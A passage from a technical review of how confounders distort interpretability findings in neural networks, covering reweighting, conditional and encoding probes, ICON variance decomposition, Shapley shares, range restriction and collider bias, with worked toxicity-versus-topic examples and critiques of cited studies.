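This failure occurs only if the activation and the concept are both nonlinearly related to the confounder. If the numbers of toxic comments had been 20, 50 and 80, the partial correlation would have been exactly zero despite the unit's threshold. Plotting the activation and the concept against the confounder is therefore a useful check before trusting a linear adjustment.

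The measured association can depend on the curve used to adjust for a confounder. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether language models that write differently also make fewer of the same mistakes. Across 703 pairs of models, the correlation was close to zero (−0.026) with a linear adjustment for capability, −0.110 with a quadratic one and −0.143 with ranks. They preferred ranks because these fitted the observed relationship better, but warn that ranking can leave some confounding if the confounder's effect is additive on the original scale.

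A rank correlation between the residuals and the confounder can reveal a trend that remains after adjustment. The ordinary correlation is not useful for this check because least squares always makes it zero. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports this check for several measures of how a model's internal state moves while it writes an answer. After a regression on the logarithm of answer length, most measures had little remaining association with length, but the variability of the path's curvature still had a moderate negative association.

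A single adjustment can also be wrong because the confounder affects different inputs differently. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the projection of activations onto their main direction of variation in the language model Pythia-1.4B. The size of this projection had a rank correlation with token frequency of about 0.54 across all tokens, but −0.62 among tokens in first position. Adjusting for frequency across all tokens would therefore shift the values for first-position tokens in the wrong direction.

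Comparing only within groups avoids both problems. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, grouped prompts by task, correct answer and length in tokens, and fitted their probes within each group. When a probe was fitted to a whole task instead, differences between groups accounted for most of its coefficient in the median case, so such a probe would largely have learned to tell answers and lengths apart. However, the groups become small. None in their evaluation data had more than 11 prompts.

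For units that are usually inactive, researchers can restrict the analysis to inputs on which the unit is active. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) does this for features that may predict which of two responses a language model prefers. It drops the pairs on which a feature is zero, then fits a logistic regression that predicts the probability of a response being preferred from the feature's sign and the difference in word count. The regression estimates how much that probability changes when the feature is positive instead of negative, at equal length. This method doesn't test whether the feature is inactive on the right inputs.

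### Reweighting the inputs

Weights can make a dataset behave as if it had a crossed design. Of the 400 comments from the previous section, half are toxic, but 80% of the political ones are. Each comment's weight is the overall share of its toxicity label divided by that label's share within its topic:

| | Comments | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, political | 160 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 100 |
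| Civil, political | 40 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 100 |
| Toxic, not political | 40 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | 100 |
| Civil, not political | 160 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 100 |

In the weighted data, topic no longer predicts toxicity. A unit whose activation depends only on topic therefore loses its association with toxicity, as it did in the crossed design. Unlike regression, weighting requires no assumption about how activation varies with topic.

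Unequal weights make the averages less precise. A standard way to measure this loss is to divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Here the result is 400² / 625 = 256, so the weighted comments give about the same precision as 256 equally weighted ones. Matching would give less precision because it would keep only 160 comments.

Weighting works only if every combination of concept and confounder is possible, a requirement statisticians call overlap or positivity. If only one of the 200 political comments were civil, it would need a weight of 100, and the result could depend on a single odd comment. If none were civil, no weight could make up for the missing comments.

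Researchers must also choose the proportions that the weights should produce. Wilam (2026) found in *Calibrated concept profiles* that changing these proportions for Python code prompts moved neurons' responses a median of 2.34 times as much as drawing new prompts did.

When a confounder has many dimensions, estimating each label's probability can be unreliable, and small errors produce extreme weights. Entropy balancing skips the probabilities and solves for the weights directly. It works as follows:

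1. Subtract the mean from the concept and from each confounder.
2. For each input, form a vector g that contains these centred values and the products of concept and confounder.
3. Require the weights to be non-negative, to add up to 1 and to make the weighted average of g zero. Concept and confounder are then uncorrelated.
4. Among all weights that satisfy these conditions, choose those with the smallest sum of weight × log(weight). These are the most even weights available.

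The solution always has the form

weight ∝ exp(−λ · g)

so the computer only has to find λ, which has one number for each condition. For the 400 comments, the centred labels are ±0.5. Their product is 0.25 for the 320 comments that are both toxic and political or neither, and −0.25 for the other 80. The two groups must have the same total weight, so each of the 80 comments needs four times the weight of each of the 320. That corresponds to λ = 2.77 for the product and gives the same weights as in the table, apart from scale. With many confounders, exact balance can be impossible or require extreme weights, so researchers often add a penalty on λ. A larger penalty makes the weights more equal and the adjustment weaker.

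### Toxicity and topic in Bloomz and Phi-3-mini

In *Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations*, Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues (2024) applied entropy balancing to the problem in the worked example. Earlier searches for the parts of a language model that produce toxic text had not adjusted for topic. Fotouhi and colleagues asked whether toxicity would still appear to depend on a few parts of the network after this adjustment.

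The researchers studied two language models, Bloomz with 1.7 billion parameters and Phi-3-mini. Both models completed prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset for testing how easily models produce toxic text. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's completions and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. The researchers defined topic by sorting the prompts into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups similar items.

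They then examined the models' multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which are large groups of neurons within each layer. For each block, they estimated an average indirect effect. This is the change in toxicity that would result if the block had the activations it has for a different prompt, while the rest of the network still received the original one. Researchers usually measure such effects by altering activations and running the network again. Fotouhi and colleagues estimated them from a single ordinary run of each prompt:

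1. They represented each prompt as a vector of 768 numbers, using the language model RoBERTa. They compressed these vectors and the block's activations to 25 dimensions each.
2. They used entropy balancing to find weights that made the prompt vectors uncorrelated with topic.
3. They found a second set of weights that made the prompt vectors uncorrelated with both topic and the block's activations.
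4. For each toxic completion, they drew 200 other prompts at random. Ratios of the two sets of weights, evaluated at the original prompt and at each new one, gave an estimate of the indirect effect.
5. They averaged these estimates after limiting the most extreme 5% at each end.

Fotouhi and colleagues repeated the analysis without including topic, then plotted the effects of all blocks for each model. The curves were less steep when topic was included, especially for Bloomz, so the effect was spread more evenly across blocks. They concluded that toxicity was less localised than it had seemed.

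Their topic clusters make this conclusion doubtful, because toxicity hardly differed between them:

| Model | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 | Cluster 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomz | 8.7% | 6.6% | 7.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 5.9% | 4.8% | 5.0% |

The toxicity rates are so similar across clusters that, whatever the clusters' sizes, the correlation between cluster and toxicity can be at most about 0.04 for Bloomz and 0.02 for Phi-3-mini. The corresponding figure in the worked example is 0.60. Even a unit that followed the clusters perfectly would barely correlate with toxicity, so there was little confounding by these clusters to remove. Three clusters are also too coarse to separate topics such as immigration and taxation. A finer division might have revealed stronger confounding, which the experiment could not adjust for.

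The curves may instead be flatter because of the balancing method. Balancing on topic adds conditions that the weights must satisfy, which changes the weights even if topic is irrelevant. Replacing the topic clusters with three random groups of the same sizes would test this. If the curves flattened just as much, topic would not be the reason.

The method also assumes overlap, meaning that any prompt could occur with any combination of topic and activations. This assumption probably does not hold. A network computes its activations from the prompt, so a given set of activations is compatible with very few prompts, often only one. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and they compressed the data to 25 dimensions partly to reduce it. Compression makes different prompts more likely to have similar activations, but it does not make every combination possible. Topic has the same problem,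 because each prompt belongs to exactly one topic cluster.

Even if the estimates are right, they apply to whole blocks. Each block's activation had 1,536 dimensions in Bloomz and 3,072 in Phi-3-mini. Toxicity could be spread across all blocks and still depend on only a few neurons in each, so the result is not evidence against the existence of a toxicity neuron.

The most direct check would be to mask the identified blocks and measure toxicity again, which Fotouhi and colleagues left to future work. If adjusting for topic improves the ranking of blocks, masking the top blocks from the adjusted ranking should reduce toxicity more than masking the top blocks from the unadjusted one. Without that comparison, their experiment shows that the adjustment changes the ranking, but not that it makes the ranking more accurate.

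### Later work on toxicity

*CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats topic as a hidden variable instead of measuring it. The paper studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Heads tend to vary together because they all respond to the same prompt, including its topic and style. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data, to summarise the activations of all heads in 32 numbers, and used this summary as the confounder. A linear model then predicts toxicity from one head's output and the summary, and its coefficients contribute to the head's score.

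This avoids having to choose topic clusters, but it is unclear what the 32 numbers represent. Wang and colleagues checked that they were stable across runs, but stability does not show that they capture topic. The summary could also contain information about toxicity, since it comes from the same activations that are supposed to reveal toxicity. In that case, the adjustment would penalise heads for tracking toxicity.

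Their study adds two tests that were missing in 2024. They masked the selected heads step by step and present this as empirical support for the selection, without claiming to have fully identified causal effects. They also shifted the selected heads' activations away from toxicity and report reducing toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods. Both tests examine whether the network uses these heads, so a head that tracks topic could still pass.

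Wang and colleagues also had a language model paraphrase sentences to create pairs of toxic and non-toxic versions with the same meaning. If the paraphrases preserve meaning, the two versions share a topic, but they can still differ in tone, length and vocabulary. Researchers who measure those properties can adjust for them with the methods above.

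## Dividing the explained variance among correlated concepts

Toxic comments may be shorter, more political and more profane than civil ones, and these properties also correlate with each other. Testing a unit against each property separately credits each one with variation the others could explain just as well, so a unit that tracks only profanity can correlate with all three. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) describes this problem in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards and neckties both occur almost only on men. Directions fitted separately for the two concepts are nearly parallel, so steering an image generator along the necktie direction also adds facial hair.

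Conditional probing, the encoding probe and ICON consider correlated concepts jointly. Researchers built all three for whole layers, which contain hundreds or thousands of units, and some of their properties change when the target is a single unit.

### Unique and shared variance

The methods extend a simple calculation with R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains. In the worked example, toxicity alone explains 0.50² = 25% of the variance in the unit's activation, and topic alone explains 0.70² = 49%. These add up to 74%, but a regression on both labels explains only 50%, because the labels overlap. Variance partitioning separates the overlap from the rest:

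unique to toxicity = R²(both) − R²(topic) = 0.50 − 0.49 = 0.01

unique to topic = R²(both) − R²(toxicity) = 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25

shared = R²(toxicity) + R²(topic) − R²(both) = 0.25 + 0.49 − 0.50 = 0.24

Toxicity seems to explain 25% of the unit's variance, but topic could also explain 24 of those 25 percentage points. Together, the two labels leave 50% of the variance unexplained.

Neuroscientists often partition variance for single voxels, which are small cubes of brain tissue in a scan. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) fits three regressions to each voxel, one on each of two sets of predictors and one on both sets together, and measures how well each regression predicts new data. New data are important because adding even an irrelevant predictor almost always raises R² on the data used for fitting. The procedure also works for units, because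 a voxel's response is one number, like a unit's activation.

Shared variance can be negative. Suppose a unit is more active on political comments and less active on insulting ones, and the two effects cancel so that its activation does not correlate with toxicity. If activation correlates with topic at 0.50, and toxicity and topic still correlate at 0.60, topic alone explains 25% of the variance and both labels together explain 39%. Toxicity then has a unique share of 14%, and the shared part is −14%. Statisticians call this suppression. Here it reveals a response to insults that does not show in the raw correlation, but *Predicting upcoming visual features during eye movements yields scene representations* (2025) warns that suppression can also inflate estimates of unique variance.

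### Conditional probing

A probe is a small model trained to predict a concept from activations. Many words have only one common part of speech, so a probe can predict part of speech by recognising the word. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) asked how much a layer of a language model reveals about part of speech beyond what the word's identity reveals.

The usual remedy was to train another probe on word vectors that ignore context, then subtract its performance from the original probe's. This fails when the layer and the word vectors contain different information. For example, a layer might encode part of speech only for ambiguous words, such as "run", which can be a noun or a verb. Since few words are ambiguous, this layer would score below the word vectors even though it contains information they lack.

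Conditional probing instead takes three steps:

1. Train a probe on the word vectors together with the layer's activations.
2. Train another probe on the word vectors together with zeros in place of the activations.
3. Subtract the performance of the second probe from that of the first.

The layer now only has to supply what the word vectors lack. If performance is the negative log loss, the difference estimates

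I(activations → concept | B) = H(concept | B) − H(concept | B, activations)

B stands for the known correlate, here the word vectors. H is the uncertainty about the concept, in bits, that remains after applying the best probe of a chosen type. The result depends on the type of probe, because a linear probe misses information that can't be decoded linearly.

ELMo is an early language model with two layers that take context into account. The older method, simple subtraction, exaggerated the difference between these layers. It gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. In RoBERTa, which has twelve such layers, the part-of-speech information that word vectors lack also persisted into deeper layers than subtraction had suggested. Conditioning on the word vectors did not change the results for sentiment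 or named entities.

Hewitt and colleagues tested only whole layers. For a single unit, researchers could test whether its activation and the topic label together predict toxicity better than topic alone. In the worked example, a linear regression on topic explains 36% of the variance in the toxicity label, and one on activation explains 25%. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives −11 points, which makes the unit look uninformative. But adding activation to the regression on topic raises the explained share from 36% to 37.3%, so the unit adds a little information. This gain is zero exactly when the partial correlation between activation and toxicity, controlling for topic, is zero.

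A probe on a whole layer can also combine units. If one unit responds to both toxicity and topic and another responds only to topic, the probe can subtract one from the other to isolate toxicity. A large gain for the layer therefore does not imply that any single unit tracks the concept.

### The encoding probe

The gain from conditional probing measures how well activations predict a concept, but not how much of the activation the concept accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measure this in *Beyond Decodability* by reversing the prediction. Their encoding probe predicts a layer's activations from many labelled properties at once, using ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They compute the unexplained variance, 1 − R², on held-out data, then remove one group of properties, refit the regression and record how much the unexplained variance rises.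 This rise is the group's unique variance given all the other groups.

Unlike probe accuracy, the method puts different properties on a common scale. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified speakers with 94.5% balanced accuracy and speech sounds with 70.3% at the best layer for each. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, we cannot tell from these figures which property shapes the activations more. Shen and colleagues found that removing either the acoustic or the phonetic properties increased the unexplained variance more than removing speaker identity did. This held in every layer, both in the original model and in a version tuned for speech recognition.

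In a version tuned to identify speakers, the top layers encoded almost nothing but the speaker. Removing speaker identity left the unexplained variance close to 1, while removing phonetic properties barely changed it. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from these layers with non-trivial accuracy.

That result does not rule out individual phonetic units. Each wav2vec2 layer has 768 units, so if all of them vary equally, a unit that follows speech sounds perfectly accounts for only 0.13% of the layer's variance. An encoding probe for the layer could easily miss it. Predicting one unit at a time avoids this problem because the explained share is then measured against that unit's own variance.

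In a second experiment, Shen and colleagues compared syntax with vocabulary in wav2vec2 and the text model BERT. They represented vocabulary with word vectors that ignore context. Removing vocabulary always increased the unexplained variance more than removing syntax did, but removing syntax increased it too. The researchers conclude that the models encode syntax beyond what vocabulary explains.

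The syntax group, however, includes each word's position and the number of words in the utterance, as well as part of speech, grammatical role and tree depth. BERT adds a position embedding to every token, so removing this group could increase the unexplained variance even if BERT encoded no grammar. Moving position and length into a separate group would show how much of the increase is due to grammar.

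The ranking of vocabulary above syntax also depends on how much detail the researchers used to describe each. Compressing the 100-dimensional word vectors to 25 dimensions preserved only about 57% of vocabulary's contribution in wav2vec2, and compressing them to 10 preserved 29%. Shen and colleagues therefore put more trust in comparisons of the same group across models, such as the finding that vocabulary and syntax both contributed more in BERT than in the speech models. The same caution applies to a single unit, because 100 numbers describing vocabulary will often explain more of its activation than one yes-or-no toxicity label, whatever the unit tracks.

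### ICON

*ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) divides all of a layer's variance among a list of concepts, the outcome that the network predicts, and an unexplained remainder. Its purpose is to detect shortcuts, such as a skin-cancer classifier's reliance on rulers in the photographs. It includes the outcome because any concept that correlates with cancer will also correlate with a layer that encodes cancer.

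ICON has two steps. H contains the layer's activations and C contains the concept and outcome labels. Both tables have one row per input, and every column is standardised.

1. Partial least squares finds weights u for the units and v for the labels that maximise the covariance Cov(Hu, Cv), with both weight vectors fixed at length 1. The result is a mixture of units that varies with a mixture of labels. ICON subtracts what each mixture accounts for from its own table and repeats the search, stopping when a new pair explains less than 1% of the total squared covariance between the tables.
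2. Within each pair, ICON ranks the labels by their squared weights in v. It then predicts the mixture of units from the labels, adding them to a regression in that order, and credits each label with the extra variance it explains. Adding up these credits across pairs gives each label's share of the layer's variance.

The shares and the unexplained remainder add up to 1. A large remainder means that the list lacks something important or that the layer encodes the listed concepts nonlinearly.

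For a single unit, the first step is trivial because there are no other units to mix, and the weights in v are proportional to the labels' correlations with the activation. ICON is then an ordinary regression that adds concepts in order of their squared correlation with the unit. In the worked example, topic enters first and is credited with 49% of the variance, toxicity adds 1%, and 50% remains unexplained.

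### How accurate ICON is

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images for which they knew each concept's true importance. They trained 90 networks and gave each method 500 images and 30 concepts, most of which did not affect the images. They scored each method by half the sum of the absolute differences between true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. "Unique variance" in the table is the drop in R² when a concept is removed from the full regression, which the paper calls partial R².

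| Part of the network | ICON | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier internal layer | 0.34 | 0.52 (each concept alone) |
| Later internal layer | 0.22 | 0.39 (unique variance) |
| Final output, a single number | 0.15 | 0.14 (unique variance) |

ICON did no better than unique variance on the final output, which is the closest of these to a single unit. Rane and colleagues attribute this to ordinary regression being more stable with a one-dimensional target. But least squares fits each unit in a layer separately, so adding units does not make the estimate for any one of them less stable.

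A more likely reason is that the concepts explain much more of the final output than of a typical internal unit. In a regression on 500 images, each irrelevant concept explains about 0.2% of the variance by chance, so 25 of them explain about 5%. This 5% matters much more if the real concepts explain only 10% of the variance than if they explain most of it. A hidden unit may therefore be harder to analyse than the final output. ICON's advantage at internal layers may not carry over to a single hidden unit, because with only one unit ICON is also an ordinary regression. More data would help. At the later internal layer, unique variance needed about 5,000 images to match ICON, whose error levelled off at about 250.

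The simulation also suited ICON's way of dividing shared variance. The concepts that shaped the images were independent of each other, and every spuriously correlated concept was linked to only one of them, with a correlation of at most 0.6. Giving shared variance to the stronger concept was therefore usually correct. The simulation could not show what happens when a network encodes two correlated concepts.

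In a second test, the researchers trained a skin-cancer classifier on photographs without a microscope lens in view, then inserted an artificial lens into some test photographs of melanomas. As they added the lens to more melanomas, its correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe assigned the lens up to 12% of the total importance of all artifacts and diagnoses, although none of the training photographs showed it. ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

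Rane and colleagues also tested whether ICON detects shortcuts that a network has learned. They trained further classifiers with the lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma photographs. ICON's importance score for the lens in the final output rose from about 0% for the clean network to 43%. However, they ran this test on photographs in which lens and melanoma correlated at only 0.30, and they tested higher correlations only with the clean network, for which the correct score was assumed to be zero. At a correlation of 0.94, ICON could attribute almost all the variance that the lens and the diagnosis share to the diagnosis, so it might also give a low score to a lens that the network relies on. Testing the lens-trained classifiers on photographs with that correlation would settle this.

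Results from brain scans suggest that even very small ICON shares can reflect a real dependence on a concept. For a network that estimates age, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the final output to actual age and left about 22% unexplained. Scan date, reaction time and alcohol use ranked next, with 0.4%, 0.1% and 0.1%. A separate test, which accounted for age and the other candidates, found that the network's estimates depended on only these three of the eight candidate concepts. A linear probe had ranked employment status highest after age, but the test found no significant dependence on it.

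### Who gets the shared variance

Rane and colleagues acknowledge that ICON's treatment of shared variance is a convention, chosen to reduce false positives. The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which averages the variance a concept adds over every order in which the concepts could enter the regression. For two concepts, this splits the shared variance equally, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) develops another rule that, for two concepts, divides the explained variance in proportion to their unique shares. The table applies these rules to the worked example.

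| Rule | Toxicity | Topic |
|---|---|---|
| Each concept alone | 25% | 49% |
| Unique variance only | 1% | 25% |
| Shapley value | 13% | 37% |
| Proportional rule | 2% | 48% |
| Strongest first (ICON) | 1% | 49% |

The last three rules all divide the full 50% of the variance that the labels explain, but toxicity's share ranges from 1% to 13%. So a paper could describe the same unit as partly a toxicity unit or as almost purely a topic unit.

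The Shapley value can assign explained variance to concepts that a unit does not respond to. In an example from *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (2026), an input with a coefficient of 0.001 has a Shapley value of 0.20 because it correlates with a more influential input. The proportional rule assigns it a value of less than one in a million. But *The Importance of Variable Importance* (2022) notes that a proportional rule has wide confidence intervals when predictors are correlated, while the Shapley value has narrow ones.

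ICON's rule can hide a concept that a unit does encode. Imagine another unit, measured on comments in which toxicity and topic correlate at 0.90. Its activation correlates with toxicity at 0.68 and with topic at 0.70. The regression coefficients are 0.26 for toxicity and 0.46 for topic, so the unit's response to toxicity is more than half as strong as its response to topic. In the original example it is only a fifth as strong. ICON nevertheless gives both units the same result, 1% for toxicity and 49% for topic. Reporting the parts separately distinguishes them:

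| | Unique to toxicity | Unique to topic | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original unit | 1% | 25% | 24% |
| Second unit | 1% | 4% | 45% |

ICON's result for the second unit is also sensitive to sampling error. If these are the true correlations, toxicity would correlate with the unit more strongly than topic does in about one in ten random samples of 400 comments. ICON would then assign nearly all of the explained variance to toxicity.

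The rule can produce the false positives it is meant to prevent. Suppose a unit's activation is the sum of political content and capital letters, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Toxicity correlates with each at 0.60, but the unit does not respond to it. Activation still correlates with toxicity at 0.85, but at only 0.71 with political content and with capital letters. Toxicity therefore enters the regression first and receives 72% of the variance, although its unique share is zero.

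Whether strongest-first is a reasonable guess depends on what networks learn from correlated concepts. In *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) trained image networks with a separate output for each of six shapes. In each training set, one pair of shapes always appeared together, and the researchers tested the network on images in which all shapes were uncorrelated. After training with paired toruses and icospheres, a network recognised toruses with 99.5% accuracy but icospheres with only 43.1%, apparently because both outputs had learned to respond to the torus. After training with paired spheres and cylinders, accuracy was 71.7% for spheres and 70.9% for cylinders, which suggests that both outputs responded to a mixture of the two shapes. Giving all the shared variance to one concept would therefore describe the first network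 well but the second badly.

Reporting unique and shared variance separately avoids guessing, but the number of parts grows quickly. Three concepts produce seven parts, and 30 produce over a billion. For a claim about one concept, researchers can treat all its known correlates as a single group, which leaves only three parts: variance unique to the concept, variance unique to the correlates, and shared variance. Collecting more inputs of the same kind makes these estimates more precise but does not reduce the shared variance. To reduce it, researchers need inputs in which the concept and its correlates are less strongly related, as in a crossed design.

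## What a weaker association after control shows

In the worked example, holding political topic fixed lowers the correlation between the unit and toxicity from 0.50 to 0.14. Several kinds of unit could produce these numbers, so we can't conclude from the drop that the unit doesn't encode toxicity, or from the remaining correlation that it does. The table lists explanations for each possible result of an adjustment and observations that would help tell them apart.

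| Association after control | Explanations that fit | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The unit tracks the concept and not this correlate; concept and correlate are hardly related in these inputs; the correlate's label is mostly noise | The correlation between concept and correlate; agreement between two independent sets of labels |
| Smaller, above zero | The unit tracks both; it tracks only the correlate, and the label is imperfect; it tracks only the concept, whose range is now narrower | Whether the slope also falls; a repeat with better labels |
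| Zero | The unit tracks only the correlate; the control contains the concept; the data are too few to show what remains | Inputs that have the concept without the correlate; the confidence interval |
| Larger | The control removed unrelated variation in activation; the unit responds to concept and correlate in opposite directions; the control is a common effect | Whether the slope also rises; a crossed design |
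| Opposite sign | Opposite responses; a common effect; a concept label that means something else once the control is fixed | A crossed design; the same analysis without the control |

An unchanged association is reassuring only if the adjustment could have changed it. Linear adjustment subtracts AZ × CZ from the correlation, so it does almost nothing if the correlate has little relation to the activation or little relation to the concept. Adjusting for random topic labels would leave the 0.50 correlation unchanged, and adjusting for clusters that barely differ in toxicity, like those of Fotouhi and colleagues, would hardly change it.

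### A narrower range of the concept

Even a unit that responds only to toxicity would correlate with it less strongly after control. Half of the 400 comments in the earlier example are toxic, but 80% of the political ones are and 20% of the others. The variance of the toxicity label is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 overall but only 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 within each topic. Toxicity now varies less, while the noise in the activation stays the same, so the correlation falls. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the concept's standard deviation shrinks to a fraction u of its original value, a correlation of r becomes

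r × u / √(1 − r² + r² × u²)

Here u is √(0.16 / 0.25) = 0.8, so the pure toxicity unit's correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.42. It would fall much further, to 0.17, if toxicity were a graded score and matching left only mildly toxic comments, with 30% of the original spread.

Range restriction does not change the slope, which here is the difference in average activation between toxic and civil comments on the same topic. In the worked example, the standardised slope falls from 0.50 to 0.125, so range restriction cannot be the main reason for the weaker correlation.

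Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, reports a similar drop in correlations across 24 concepts. Billa scored each concept by how often a language model's output layer picks the right next word when applied to an intermediate layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a concept's best score correlated at 0.86 with how far steering could raise the probability of a chosen answer. Among concepts that scored above 0.1, the correlation was only about 0.5. The narrower range of scores may explain the drop, or the 0.86 may mostly reflect the difference between concepts that score near zero, for which steering has almost no effect, and the rest. In Qwen-7B, the same cut-off lowered the correlation only from 0.90 to 0.86.

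### Controls that contain part of the concept

Adjusting for insulting words will remove most of the association between toxicity and almost any unit, because insulting words are usually what makes a comment toxic. Suppose 160 of the 200 toxic comments contain a word from a list of insults, and none of the 200 civil comments do. Every comment with a listed word is then toxic, so these comments can't show whether the unit distinguishes toxic comments from civil ones. The only remaining evidence is the comparison between the other 40 toxic comments and the 200 civil ones.

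If a unit responds only to the listed words, controlling for them would remove its entire association with toxicity, even though the unit tracks the most common form of toxicity. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) distinguishes explicit toxicity, such as slurs, from implicit toxicity, which relies on coded language and stereotypes and is harder to detect with keywords. Researchers who adjust for insulting words are testing for something close to implicit toxicity, and they should name that as the concept.

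Topic can also be part of toxicity, because hostility usually has a target. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts that singled out specific people or groups were more likely to lead to toxic responses. A topic label that separates comments about immigrants from comments about taxes partly records who the target is. Close correlates often overlap with a concept in this way. *MANCE* (2026), which tests methods for erasing concepts from a network, describes the photo attributes most correlated with "Male" as partial proxies for it.

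Shen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which grammatical category explains nothing about a layer's activations once a regression includes word identity. This result is guaranteed if every word in the data belongs to only one category, because a regression with an indicator for each word can reproduce any difference between nouns and verbs. Category would then explain no additional variance, even in a unit that is active on all verbs and nothing else. Researchers can test for such a unit with words that were not in the regression. The unit should respond to new verbs too, but the indicators provide no information about new words.

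It can be hard to decide whether a control variable is part of the concept. In one set of Amazon reviews, negations such as "not" occur in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, had a language model add or remove negations while keeping the opinion the same, for example by replacing "doesn't work" with "fails". If a direction for negative sentiment also responded to negation, removing a negation should lower its score. But when directions were fitted to data where negation and sentiment were unrelated, removing a negation slightly raised the score. Klein attributes this to "bad" expressing a stronger opinion than "not good". The edits probably changed the sentiment a little, although two language models had checked them for such changes.

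### Units that respond to both properties

A unit may respond to both toxicity and topic. Adjusting for topic then weakens its association with toxicity, but the part that remains is real. Klein points out that AUC can't reveal that a unit mixes the two. Suppose a score equals toxicity plus half of topic, where both labels are 0 or 1. Toxic comments score 1 or 1.5 and civil ones score 0 or 0.5, so the AUC is a perfect 1 even though the score also depends on topic.

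Klein found that directions that predict whether a restaurant review praises the service can also respond strongly to the review's opinion of the food. In the data used to fit these directions, opinions of food and service agreed in 90% of reviews. In Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the opinion of the food moved the service score by 46% to 89% of the gap between reviews with good and bad service, even for directions with close to the best accuracy. The most accurate directions also responded fully to changes in the opinion of the service, so a weaker association after adjusting for food would not mean that they do not respond to service.

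Much of this mixture came from the data used to fit the directions. When food and service were unrelated in those data, the same test moved the score by only 2% to 28% of the gap. Researchers who find that a direction responds to two properties should refit it on balanced data before attributing the mixture to the network. This step doesn't apply to individual neurons, because nobody fits them to labels after training.

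Refitting with the confounder included controls for it better than adjusting the scores afterwards. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using networks that predict an outcome such as alcohol misuse from brain scans. If, for social reasons, men in the data misuse alcohol more often, the network learns to give male-looking brains higher scores. Subtracting each sex's average removes the difference between men and women, but this bias can still give the most male-looking brains higher scores than other men's. The subtraction also removes any real effect that sex has on misuse through the brain. Pfeuffer and colleagues instead include sex when they fit the network's final layer.

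### Conditioning on a common effect

Control can also create an association that was not there. *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes from Genome-Wide Association Study* gives the example of an ear, nose and throat clinic. Even if ear infections and throat infections are unrelated in the population, they are related among the clinic's patients. A patient without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since they had some reason to come. Clinic attendance is a collider, meaning a common effect of the two infections. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, discusses the same problem among hospital patients under the name Berkson's paradox.

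Datasets of text can have the same flaw. Suppose a forum has 100 comments for each combination of toxicity and topic, so the two are unrelated. Readers report every comment that is toxic, political or both, and researchers download only the reported comments:

| | Political | Not political |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Civil | 100 | 0 |

Toxicity and topic now correlate at −0.50. A unit that responds only to politics is active on every civil comment but only half of the toxic ones, so it looks like a civility unit.

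Downloading the whole forum and adjusting for whether readers reported a comment would not help, because the partial correlation between this unit and toxicity would again be −0.50. *Reducing bias through directed acyclic graphs* therefore uses "conditioning" to mean restricting a sample as well as stratification and regression. Adjusting for a consequence of the common effect, such as whether a moderator deleted the reported comment, can cause the same problem. *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* adds that either kind of conditioning can change the strength of an existing association.

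The selection may have happened before the researchers obtained their data. *Selection Bias Induced Spurious Correlations in Large Language Models* (2022) examines this for Wikipedia biographies. In its causal diagram, gender, date and place all affect a variable called access, and selection into the dataset depends on access. Gender can then correlate with date and place among the biographies even if it is otherwise unrelated to them, and a language model can learn this association.

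A classifier score can also be a common effect of toxicity and topic, though less obviously. An "offensiveness" score, for example, might rise with both insults and political content. Adjusting for it could then make a topic unit appear to respond negatively to toxicity. Adjusting for other units in the network can create the same kind of false association. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that popular methods assign importance to features that have no association with the target, because these features share a common effect with it. In the offensiveness example, adjusting for topic as well as the score would remove the false association, if the topic label is accurate.

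These errors can reverse the sign of an association. *cc-Shapley* (2026) found such reversals in hand-built problems with two variables, and distortions in real data. It concludes that to remove these errors, researchers need interventions or prior knowledge of what causes what.

### Other reasons for a larger or reversed association

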